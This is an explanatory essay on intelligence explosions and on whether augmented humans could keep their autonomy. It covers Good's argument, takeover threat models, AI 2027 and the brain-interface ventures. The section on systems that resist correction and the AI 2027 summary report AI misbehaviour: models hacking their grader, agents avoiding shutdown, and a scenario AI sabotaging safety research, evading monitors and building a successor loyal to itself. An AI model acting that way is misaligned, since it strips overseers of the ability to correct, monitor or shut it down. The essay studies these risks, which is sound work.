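# Intelligence explosions and whether augmented humans could keep their autonomy

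## Intelligence explosion, augmentation and autonomy explained

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems help build better AI, so that years of AI progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained a fringe speculation for decades. It has become a practical concern because AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that develop them. If this trend continues far enough, AI could outperform people at nearly all intellectual work before governments or AI companies have decided how to respond.

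One proposed response is human augmentation, which means raising a person's mental abilities by any means, from a chatbot on a phone to an implant in the brain. Its advocates hope that augmented people could keep running their own affairs alongside far more capable machines. Whether they could depends on how fast people and machines can each improve, and on what "running their own affairs" means, since people use phrases like that for at least three different things.

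### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

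Good attached a condition, which retellings sometimes drop, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He supposed that the machine would explain the method of control to people, rather than that they would work it out themselves, so human control would depend on the machine's cooperation from the start. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this hopeless, replying in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

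An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen by 1978. He was badly wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

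The argument depends on a crucial assumption that Good left unstated. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the reasoning as numbered premises and located this assumption in the step from "more intelligent" to "better at making intelligent systems". He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation yielded a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but together they would come to only about 21%, so there would be no explosion. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems were no better at design.

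Chalmers says his argument for an intelligence explosion works even if "intelligence" is not one measurable thing. It needs only some capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, since a good programmer can write a program that programs better still. Other abilities then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with that capacity. Chalmers suggests that calculation might keep pace and wisdom might not, so an explosion could produce systems that are superb researchers but mediocre judges of what people need. The conclusion also holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for anything that keeps systems from using their capacities to create further systems, such as deliberate prevention by people.

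Superintelligence, the far end of the process, is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers set different thresholds for it. Chalmers requires a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. By that standard, an augmented person who hoped to keep up would need to match roughly a whole research field, not just its best member.

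### A loop that runs through an organisation

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of producing more capable AI, is the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. The name suggests a program that rewrites its own source code, and computer scientists have developed a theory of such a program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, practical systems that edit themselves now do without such proofs. They try a change and check whether it helps, usually on tests that people wrote, and their gains tend to level off.

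In the more important loop, an organisation uses one AI system to help build the next. At a company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for example, the current model writes much of the code that will train its successor. It also produces worked answers for the successor to learn from, runs trial experiments and looks for bugs in engineers' code. Once the new model is trained, staff give it the same jobs, and it does them better or takes on more of them. No program in this cycle rewrites itself, because the model that writes the training code and the model that the training produces are separate systems. The organisation as a whole, including its staff, data and computers, improves from one round to the next.

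The engineer Eric Drexler described this early on. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, contrasted an agent that strives to become more capable with a base of AI technology that advances "at AI speed", and expected the technology base. Genewein and colleagues separate three ways in which the loop can turn:

- AI systems produce better code and designs for their successors, down to the chips.
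- They produce papers, proofs, software tools and training examples that save later systems the effort of working the same things out.
- Many systems divide up the work and specialise, and the resources they save pay for more systems and finer specialisation.

Only the first of these resembles a program that rewrites itself, and even there one system usually works on the design of another. Good noted in 1962 that the number of machines might not matter much. If machines communicated closely enough, whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition.

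Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, describes the loop at one company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. People still chose the goals and decided which results to trust. They also reviewed code, which had become a bottleneck because Claude wrote it faster than they could read it.

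In one Anthropic study, people chose an open research problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem was how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest expected scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

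Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the final stage, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. *From AGI to ASI* also counts partial loops. This broader usage suits questions about autonomy better because people leave the loop gradually. They hand over writing code, then testing it, then perhaps reviewing it, and each handover changes what they can still decide.

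The broad usage needs a lower limit, or every use of AI by a software company would qualify. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines the loop as beginning when AI improves the research process itself, which excludes AI that only makes a product more efficient. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) adds a scale for how much of the loop a system closes. A chatbot that revises its own answer is near the low end, and agents that train their successors would be at the high end.

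### Kinds of human augmentation

The hope of raising human abilities is as old as the argument about machines. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines turned out to have a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". Vinge later listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological improvement of the human mind and an interface between person and computer so close that the user would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. The augmentation methods now under discussion fall into five groups.

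- AI tools used from outside the body. A lawyer asks an AI system to find the weak points in a contract before signing it. Vinge's example from 1993 was a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation, who together could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.
- Drugs and stimulation. A night-shift worker takes modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to stay alert. Stimulation aims at similar effects with electricity or magnetism, for instance through electrodes on the scalp that pass a weak current while someone practises a task.
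- Brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. A paralysed person with electrodes in the brain moves a cursor across a screen by trying to move a hand.
- Embryo selection and gene editing. A couple at a fertility clinic has several embryos and chooses the one whose DNA predicts the highest test scores. Gene editing would change the DNA of an embryo directly. Either way the person with the raised abilities is the child, who had no say in the matter.
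- Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. In the simplest version, technicians would scan someone's brain and start the copy on a computer. This remains hypothetical for human beings.

These groups differ in how much they alter the person. Someone can close a laptop, and a drug wears off, but an edited genome stays for life. They also differ in the kind of gain they offer. Chalmers points out that making a brain emulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent. An emulated person would gain from faster hardware, from running as many copies, or from later changes to the software.

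The boundary between augmented people and AI also depends partly on definition. Chalmers counts a person with a sufficiently powerful implant as an artificial system of greater than human intelligence, and accepts that such people might find further methods of enhancement and so start their own intelligence explosion.

### Personal and collective autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form, examine and act on aims that are their own. It is hard to say which aims are a person's own, since outside influences shape everyone's aims. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered the best-known answer in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He observed that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants a drug, wishes not to act on that craving, and takes the drug anyway, against their own will. In Frankfurt's view, people govern themselves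 when they endorse the desires that move them to act. An implant that helped the addict resist the craving would therefore increase the addict's autonomy, even though a machine helped them do it.

However, something outside the person could also produce the endorsement. A device that created a craving might also make the person approve of it. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account, therefore required that the person's reflection itself be free of manipulation.

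On relational accounts, autonomy depends on a person's standing among other people as well as their state of mind. Marina Oshana argued for such an account in "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998). She denies that a man who has freely agreed to be a slave is autonomous, even if he is content with his life, endorses his desires and acts on them, because someone else has the authority to decide how he lives. Similarly, if someone is happy with an implant but its manufacturer may change the settings at will, the wearer meets Frankfurt's test for autonomy but not Oshana's.

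Collective autonomy is a society's capacity to set its own course and to reverse it. The capacity to reverse course is easier to lose without noticing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the extreme case permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people go on living in material comfort. Delegation alone does not amount to this. A country could let AI run its power grid and stay in charge if it kept engineers who could run the grid without AI and a legislature able to order the change. If the engineers retired and nobody trained new ones, the country would still have the legal right to reverse course but could no longer use it.

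Personal and collective autonomy can exist without each other. Everyone in a country might choose their own work, friends and religion even though elections had no effect on how AI developed. A society could also keep full control of its direction and use that control to forbid its members from doing many things.

### Three things that "keeping autonomy" can mean

In the most demanding sense, keeping autonomy means matching the machines in ability. People would become about as capable as the most capable systems, so they would understand what those systems do and could compete with them. Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in a world with such systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Matching corresponds to integration, his preferred option, in which people become superintelligent too.

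Autonomy can also mean directing machines more able than oneself. Good's docility condition describes such a world, as does Drexler's forecast that advanced systems will prepare options and human decision-makers, unwilling to give up their power, will choose among them. The idea has some support in ordinary life, where a patient can decide whether to have an operation that only the surgeon understands. But the patient can get a second opinion, and relies on courts and medical boards to punish a surgeon who lies. Vinge's remark about rabbits implies that no such arrangement could hold across a large enough gap in ability.

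People who can no longer match an AI system's abilities may still be able to direct it. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point at which a system working alone does as well as the same system working with a large group of people. They preferred a different definition, partly because this one makes it easy to overlook that people would still be needed to use the system for results they found worthwhile, even if they had no thinking left to contribute. That leaves people the role of choosing results, though it is harder to say whether they could tell good ones from bad.

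Keeping autonomy can also mean being left free to run one's own life, without matching or controlling the machines. The Amish live roughly like this in the United States. They use less advanced technology than the society around them and do not govern that society, but they farm, marry and worship largely as they choose because it lets them. People who had only this kind of autonomy would likewise depend on whoever or whatever held power to leave them alone.

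A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose a surgeon accepts an implant that lets her reason as well as the best machines. The hospital owns the implant, picks her cases and sets her hours, and her contract forbids her to leave. She matches the machines, but she directs none of them and is not free to run her own life. A farmer has no implant and no say over any machine, but nobody interferes with how he lives. The health minister, who also has no implant, chooses among plans that the machines draw up, and they carry out her choice. But her security service decides where she sleeps and whom she may meet.

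## How an intelligence explosion could take decisions out of human hands

There are three main accounts of how people could lose any of these kinds of autonomy during an intelligence explosion. In the first, an AI system with aims its developers never intended becomes able to resist correction. In the second, a few people control the leading AI system and no longer need anyone else's cooperation. In the third, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind, and eventually people have no important decisions left to make, though no person or AI has seized power.

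All three accounts start from AI doing more of the research that produces better AI, which is already happening. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on new models. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports that Claude had some part in 90% of the work, but also that critics regard this as little more than automated coding. There is much less evidence for the later steps in each account. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the rest.

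### Why speed matters

Each of these things could happen slowly, but speed makes them harder to prevent, mainly because people do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first atomic test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the United States would have chosen a much riskier course.

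MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause an acceleration on this scale. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. Once AI research effort matched human effort, it would account for most of the growth in research, and a century's worth of technological progress could follow in under ten years. They accept that fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would lag behind mathematics and computer science.

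An augmentation that made people think faster would solve part of this problem. It would help less with elections, court cases and treaty negotiations, which follow fixed schedules and involve many people, most of whom might not be augmented.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up work on AI capabilities more than the activities that reduce the risk: technical safety research, deliberation inside the AI company, and the public's efforts to understand and respond. AI could do safety research too, but part of that research consists of people satisfying themselves that a system is trustworthy, which takes human time however fast the AI is.

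### A system that resists correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An AI system might gain one as follows:

1. AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This is happening now, under human supervision.
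2. Training produces a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Small examples exist. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, cite an OpenAI training run in which models hacked the system that graded them. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning.
3. The system acts to avoid correction or shutdown. There are early signs of this. Scribner reports that researchers found some in AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
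4. The system gives its successor the same aims. Researchers have found that some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data, Scribner adds. A system that passed its aims on deliberately is still conjecture.
5. The system or its successor gains a decisive strategic advantage. The result is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down AI systems. This is also conjecture.

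No step in this chain requires a hostile machine. Staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any task, so a system might pursue both as a means to something else. Sienicki and Sienicki make this argument but add that not every capable system would necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

Ord gives two reasons why speed would make this chain more dangerous. First, a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. Replacing a faulty product ordinarily removes the fault, but if a faulty AI system helps to build its replacement, the fault may survive. Second, larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from weaker ones. A moderately capable system that tried to evade correction would probably fail, and its developers would learn from the attempt. If developers went straight to a far more capable system, the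 first serious attempt might succeed.

### *AI 2027*, month by month

The scenario *AI 2027* shows this chain in detail. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to build the next. By January 2027, its system Agent-2 has tripled the company's algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power, and each researcher manages a team of AIs. In February, China steals Agent-2, which puts more pressure on both countries to hurry.

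In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it. Earlier systems reasoned in written text, which researchers could read. Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers, so the staff must either ask it to summarise its thoughts or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools. People need several days to check a day of its work, and they rely on Agent-2 to help. When the safety team tests Agent-3 in April, it passes honesty tests on well-defined technical tasks, where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones. On other tasks, they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying.

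The President's advisers agree in May that human-level AI is close, but most officials still underestimate the pace, and America's allies know little about it. By June, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers still can, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. In July, the company sells a cheaper version of its AI to the public. In August, the White House considers a treaty with China but prefers to extend the American lead.

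In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about fifty times as fast as people. The human staff "can barely follow along anymore" and oversee the AIs much as a board of directors oversees a company. Agent-3 helps monitor Agent-4 but cannot understand its reasoning either. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

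The safety team finds some clues, but no single one is conclusive. For example, when researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, as if the system had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In October, someone leaks the team's warning to the press, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings.

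Augmented researchers might cope better in April. Someone who could read and reason several times faster than usual could check one copy's daily output in a day, but there are already 200,000 copies. By September, the copies of Agent-4 have as much thinking time as 15 million people who never sleep, and no plausible number of faster readers could check their work. Augmentation would help more if it let even a few people understand Agent-4's private reasoning, because the committee mainly needs to know whether the system is working against it.

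### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* gives 2027 as the single most likely year, not as a firm date. A note to it explains that the authors' medians, the dates by which each thought the outcome as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2035 at publication. Their estimates have since moved later and then earlier again.

Most of these revisions concern the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's first author, gave late 2029 as his median estimate for this. He moved it to mid-2028 that spring, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

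In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas the scenario fits it into 2027. By the summer, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. The project also acknowledged a clear miss, since the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and this had apparently not happened. Its forecasts now assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

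*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 and put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, the researcher debating him, put that chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median for full automation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more alarming prediction by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These are individual judgements, and the size of the disagreement is a reason not to plan around any one date.

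### A small group that needs nobody else

The two endings of *AI 2027* involve different losses of control. In one, nobody controls the AIs. In the other, as a Lawfare interview about the scenario explains, OpenBrain works out how to give its AIs the goals it wants. The oversight committee, which includes company executives and the President, chooses those goals and so ends up in charge. Solving the alignment problem could therefore make this second danger worse, because obedient AI is more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

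*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) gives the main account of how this could happen. Anyone who seizes power now needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on, and all of them can refuse. AI that did these jobs would remove that check. The leader of a country or company might openly build AI that was loyal to them alone. Someone might secretly build the same loyalty into systems that other people trusted. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

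Exclusive access to advanced AI already exists in a mild form. According to figures from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. AI has also taken over much of the work of software engineers. But armies, police forces and courts are still made up of people, so a would-be dictator needs their cooperation. AI secretly loyal to one person and AI-enabled coups are still conjecture.

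Someone who used AI to seize power might lose that power to the AI. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power.

Ord also argues that speed matters because it makes small leads decisive. A two-month lead normally amounts to two months of progress. If the leader's research ran at fifty times the normal pace for those two months, the lead would amount to more than eight years of normal progress. A rival that had been close behind could then no longer deter the leader, and neither could a government that had relied on rivals to keep each other in check.

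Augmentation would not give people much protection against a group like this. Soldiers and engineers have influence because the people in charge need them, and a brilliant soldier whom a machine can replace has no more influence than an ordinary one. Augmented people would have leverage only while they could do necessary jobs that AI could not. Augmentation might even help the plotters, because five leaders who could each direct ten times as many AI systems as before would need fewer accomplices.

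### Decisions handed over one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup or a machine rebellion. The researchers think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems cannot work without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI replaced people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve them.

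Competition could push organisations to replace human decision-makers with AI even if nobody wanted the result. Suppose a freight company has its managers approve every route its AI proposes. A rival lets its AI act at once, delivers sooner and takes the first company's customers. The first company then drops the approval step to survive, although its managers still think the step is wise. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face similar pressure in defence and economic planning. They also expect people to stop training for work that AI will soon do, which would make it harder to take the work back.

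| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companies and governments give AI work that people used to do. | Under way, most clearly in software |
| Organisations that keep close human oversight fall behind, so they give it up. | Partial: human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company still does it |
| The economy and the state depend less on people and respond less to what they want. | Conjecture for AI: Kulveit and colleagues found that labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for over a century |
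| People can no longer command resources or change course. | Conjecture |

People could grow richer while AI systems make a rising share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and the prosperity could keep people from noticing that they are losing control. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

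This route does not depend on an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would leave less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to learn about dangers such as online radicalisation and social media addiction. Rapid progress would also put cautious companies at a greater disadvantage. If AI improved noticeably every month, a company that spent six months testing each system before trusting it would always be using an old one.

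Accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* have a weakness in that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at some essential work, companies and governments would still need them.

Augmented people could keep their economic influence for longer, because employers would have more reason to hire them. However, a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but would have to train and augment each person separately. Whole brain emulations would be an exception, since their owners could copy them too. Augmented managers would also face the same competition as the freight company. If they could approve routes ten times as fast as before but the rival's AI was a thousand times as fast, they would still lose customers by insisting on approving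 each route.

### Law, ownership and physical limits

An objection to all three accounts is that ability does not by itself bring power, and people start with nearly all the power. They own the companies and data centres, make the laws, and run the courts and police that enforce them. AI also needs chips and electricity, which depend on factories and power stations that take years to build. Even in *AI 2027*, Agent-4's 300,000 fast-thinking copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fifty-fold, because they lack the computing power to run all their experiments.

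Physical limits give people time to act, and those who control the data centres can switch them off, but it is hard to know when to do so. In August of the AI 2027 scenario, officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In October, the committee has the authority to stop Agent-4, but the evidence is unclear and stopping might give China the lead.

Ownership protects human control less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay wealthy through shares or government payments while losing control of the economy. A shareholder who cannot understand the company's plans has to accept an AI's advice about them. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. If taxes on AI companies paid for the state and AI systems ran its police, the government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. It could also use AI to write and interpret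 the law, until people needed AI to learn their rights.

Democratic governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the state when the state no longer depended on them. They also don't expect business, government and public opinion to keep each other in check, because each can influence the others in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway policy and public attitudes.

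The best evidence for this argument comes from states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can become less responsive to the public. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't tell from Norway whether those institutions would survive if the state needed none of these things from its people.

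## The case that augmented humans can keep up

Advocates of augmentation accept much of this danger but propose a different remedy. If people stand to lose power because machines become more capable than they are, they argue, people could acquire the machines' abilities. The idea is older than the technology it now relies on, and its supporters include Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both run AI companies.

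### Vinge's easier road and Chalmers's safer one

Vinge made the proposal in 1993 under the name "intelligence amplification". He thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Engineers could build on a mind that already works, while AI researchers would first have to find out what people are and then build machines with all the same qualities. He also pointed out that amplification happens all the time without anyone planning it, because better ways to find or share information let people do more.

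Most of the research Vinge suggested was modest, such as letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments and designing decision-support programs to take more guidance from their users. Direct links to the brain were more ambitious. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Adding a fast new channel alongside the existing senses seemed far harder, and he wondered whether the wiring would need to be in place while an embryo's brain was still forming.

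Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was also clearly safer than AI but admitted he could not. One early reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one. Still, the best outcome he could imagine was that people would become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to stay as they were.

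Chalmers took a more favourable view of safety in 2010, arguing that an enhanced person or a brain emulation would probably keep the basic values of the human it came from. Those values have faults, but people understand them well, whereas a machine built from scratch might have values that nobody intended. Chalmers therefore advised building human-based systems first if possible, though he thought other kinds of AI might well arrive sooner. He and Vinge differ mainly over whether the familiar dangers of human values are preferable to the unfamiliar dangers of a machine's values.

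Chalmers preferred integration partly because the alternatives looked poor. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Living as inferiors beside systems that ran enormously faster might be unworkable, and it would make human lives seem less significant. He also noted that people might be able to fall behind and catch up later, because AI systems that valued human enhancement could help them. To match such systems in the long run, however, people would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely, by replacing it piece by piece or scanning it into a computer.

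### The argument in four premises

More recent versions of the argument differ in emphasis, but most of them rely on the same four premises:

1. AI adds ability that people can use as their own.
2. The main limit on this is the interface, meaning whatever carries information between the person and the machine.
3. People can build much better interfaces, partly with AI's help.
4. People who are closely enough joined to AI share in its growth.

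Suppose an architect wants an AI system to design a school. She spends an hour describing what she has in mind, and the system produces drawings in ten seconds. A system twice as fast would save her five seconds, but an interface that took the idea straight from her brain might save most of the hour. Once she had the interface, she could also do more each time a better AI model came out, without another operation, because the model would run on a computer outside her head.

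On this argument, augmented people could in principle advance as fast as AI if their improvements came through software, even though brains change slowly and surgeons could not replace an implant every few months.

History gives some support to the premise that people can use a machine's abilities as their own. In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compares AI to writing. Before writing, people could not look back over their own thoughts, so they must have been limited to the simplest chains of reasoning. Writing made new kinds of thinking possible without changing the brain's biology. Musk makes a similar point about phones and laptops, which he thinks already make their owners cyborgs.

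### Musk and the slow link

Musk co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, and his case for it assumes that the interface is the limit. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he estimated that people communicate at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. The estimate is probably a little low, because a word carries more than one bit. Someone who spoke 16,000 words a day at ten bits a word would average nearly two bits per second.

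The correction matters little when comparing people with computers. Musk told the Chinese broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that people peak at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange a trillion, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026). That is a ratio of ten billion to one. He said that for an AI that fast, communicating with a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

Musk thinks this would be a problem even if the AI were friendly, since it would still have to wait for people to tell it what they wanted. He concludes that any technology that speeds up human communication will better align people with machines. It might also make communication more accurate, since a speaker now has to compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener can reconstruct it. But Musk accepts that this compression may be useful, because it forces people to work out what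 matters most. He also concedes that present devices are far slower than he wants.

A faster link would not by itself give a more capable AI any reason to do what people want. Musk answers that the human brain already contains a smarter system that serves a simpler one. In his account, the primitive limbic system supplies basic desires, such as for food or sex, and the much smarter cortex spends most of its effort satisfying them. He sees computers as a third layer that serves the other two, and suggests that a superintelligent AI might extend this layer, with humans as its "source of will".

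This is a good reply to Vinge's remark about rabbits because it gives an example in which the less intelligent party sets the aims. But the comparison is weak in one respect. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI model that a company owns and connects to millions of people has no such tie to any of them.

Musk has not always claimed that people would be in charge. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying in 2019 that a fast interface would give people the option to "go along for the ride", which does not necessarily mean having control. By July 2026, he doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a forum user's summary of his interview with *The Economist* (SmokingJoe, 2026).

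He has also given a political reason for Neuralink. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said he wanted to democratise intelligence so that nobody could monopolise it. Widespread augmentation might make it harder for a small group to seize power through exclusive access to AI. But a company that supplied both the implants and the AI could have the monopoly itself.

### Altman and Merge Labs

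In *The Merge* (2017), Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for joining with AI to avoid conflict, a reason that has little to do with the speed of the link. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and that merging would put people and machines on the same team. The merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become close friends with a chatbot. If no merge succeeded, he thought humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

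Altman believed that the merge had already begun, but his evidence counts against the hope that merging will protect autonomy, because in each of his examples software gained influence over people as they grew closer to it. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, and that social media feeds determine how they feel. He had been addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to resist.

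Altman's recent public language is milder. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them. But he also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes its plan to read the brain with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres deep, compared with a few millimetres for current electrodes. The company would also put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* quotes a statement that the company wants to increase both the speed of the link and the share of the brain it covers "by several orders of magnitude".

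OpenAI, which invested in the company, expects AI to speed up the neuroscience and engineering needed to build the device (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). It also expects AI software to work out what the user intends from limited and noisy signals. If this worked well, the device would not have to record every relevant neuron, but the software would be guessing at part of what the user meant.

Alex Blania, another co-founder, considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks people will need a way to use very capable AI to be more creative and to understand more themselves. He admits that much scientific risk remains and that the work will probably take many years. Merge Labs will begin with patients, as Neuralink has. Its co-founder Sumner Norman argues that restoring abilities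 and adding new ones lie on a continuum, so technology that helps people recover lost functions could later give them functions they never had.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also thinks the interface is the obstacle, because phones and other external devices slow people's access to AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Kurzweil now advises Subsense, which hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. The company is still experimenting on mice. Musk, Altman and Kurzweil all work with companies that hope to sell interfaces, which is a reason to be careful about their claim that the interface is the obstacle.

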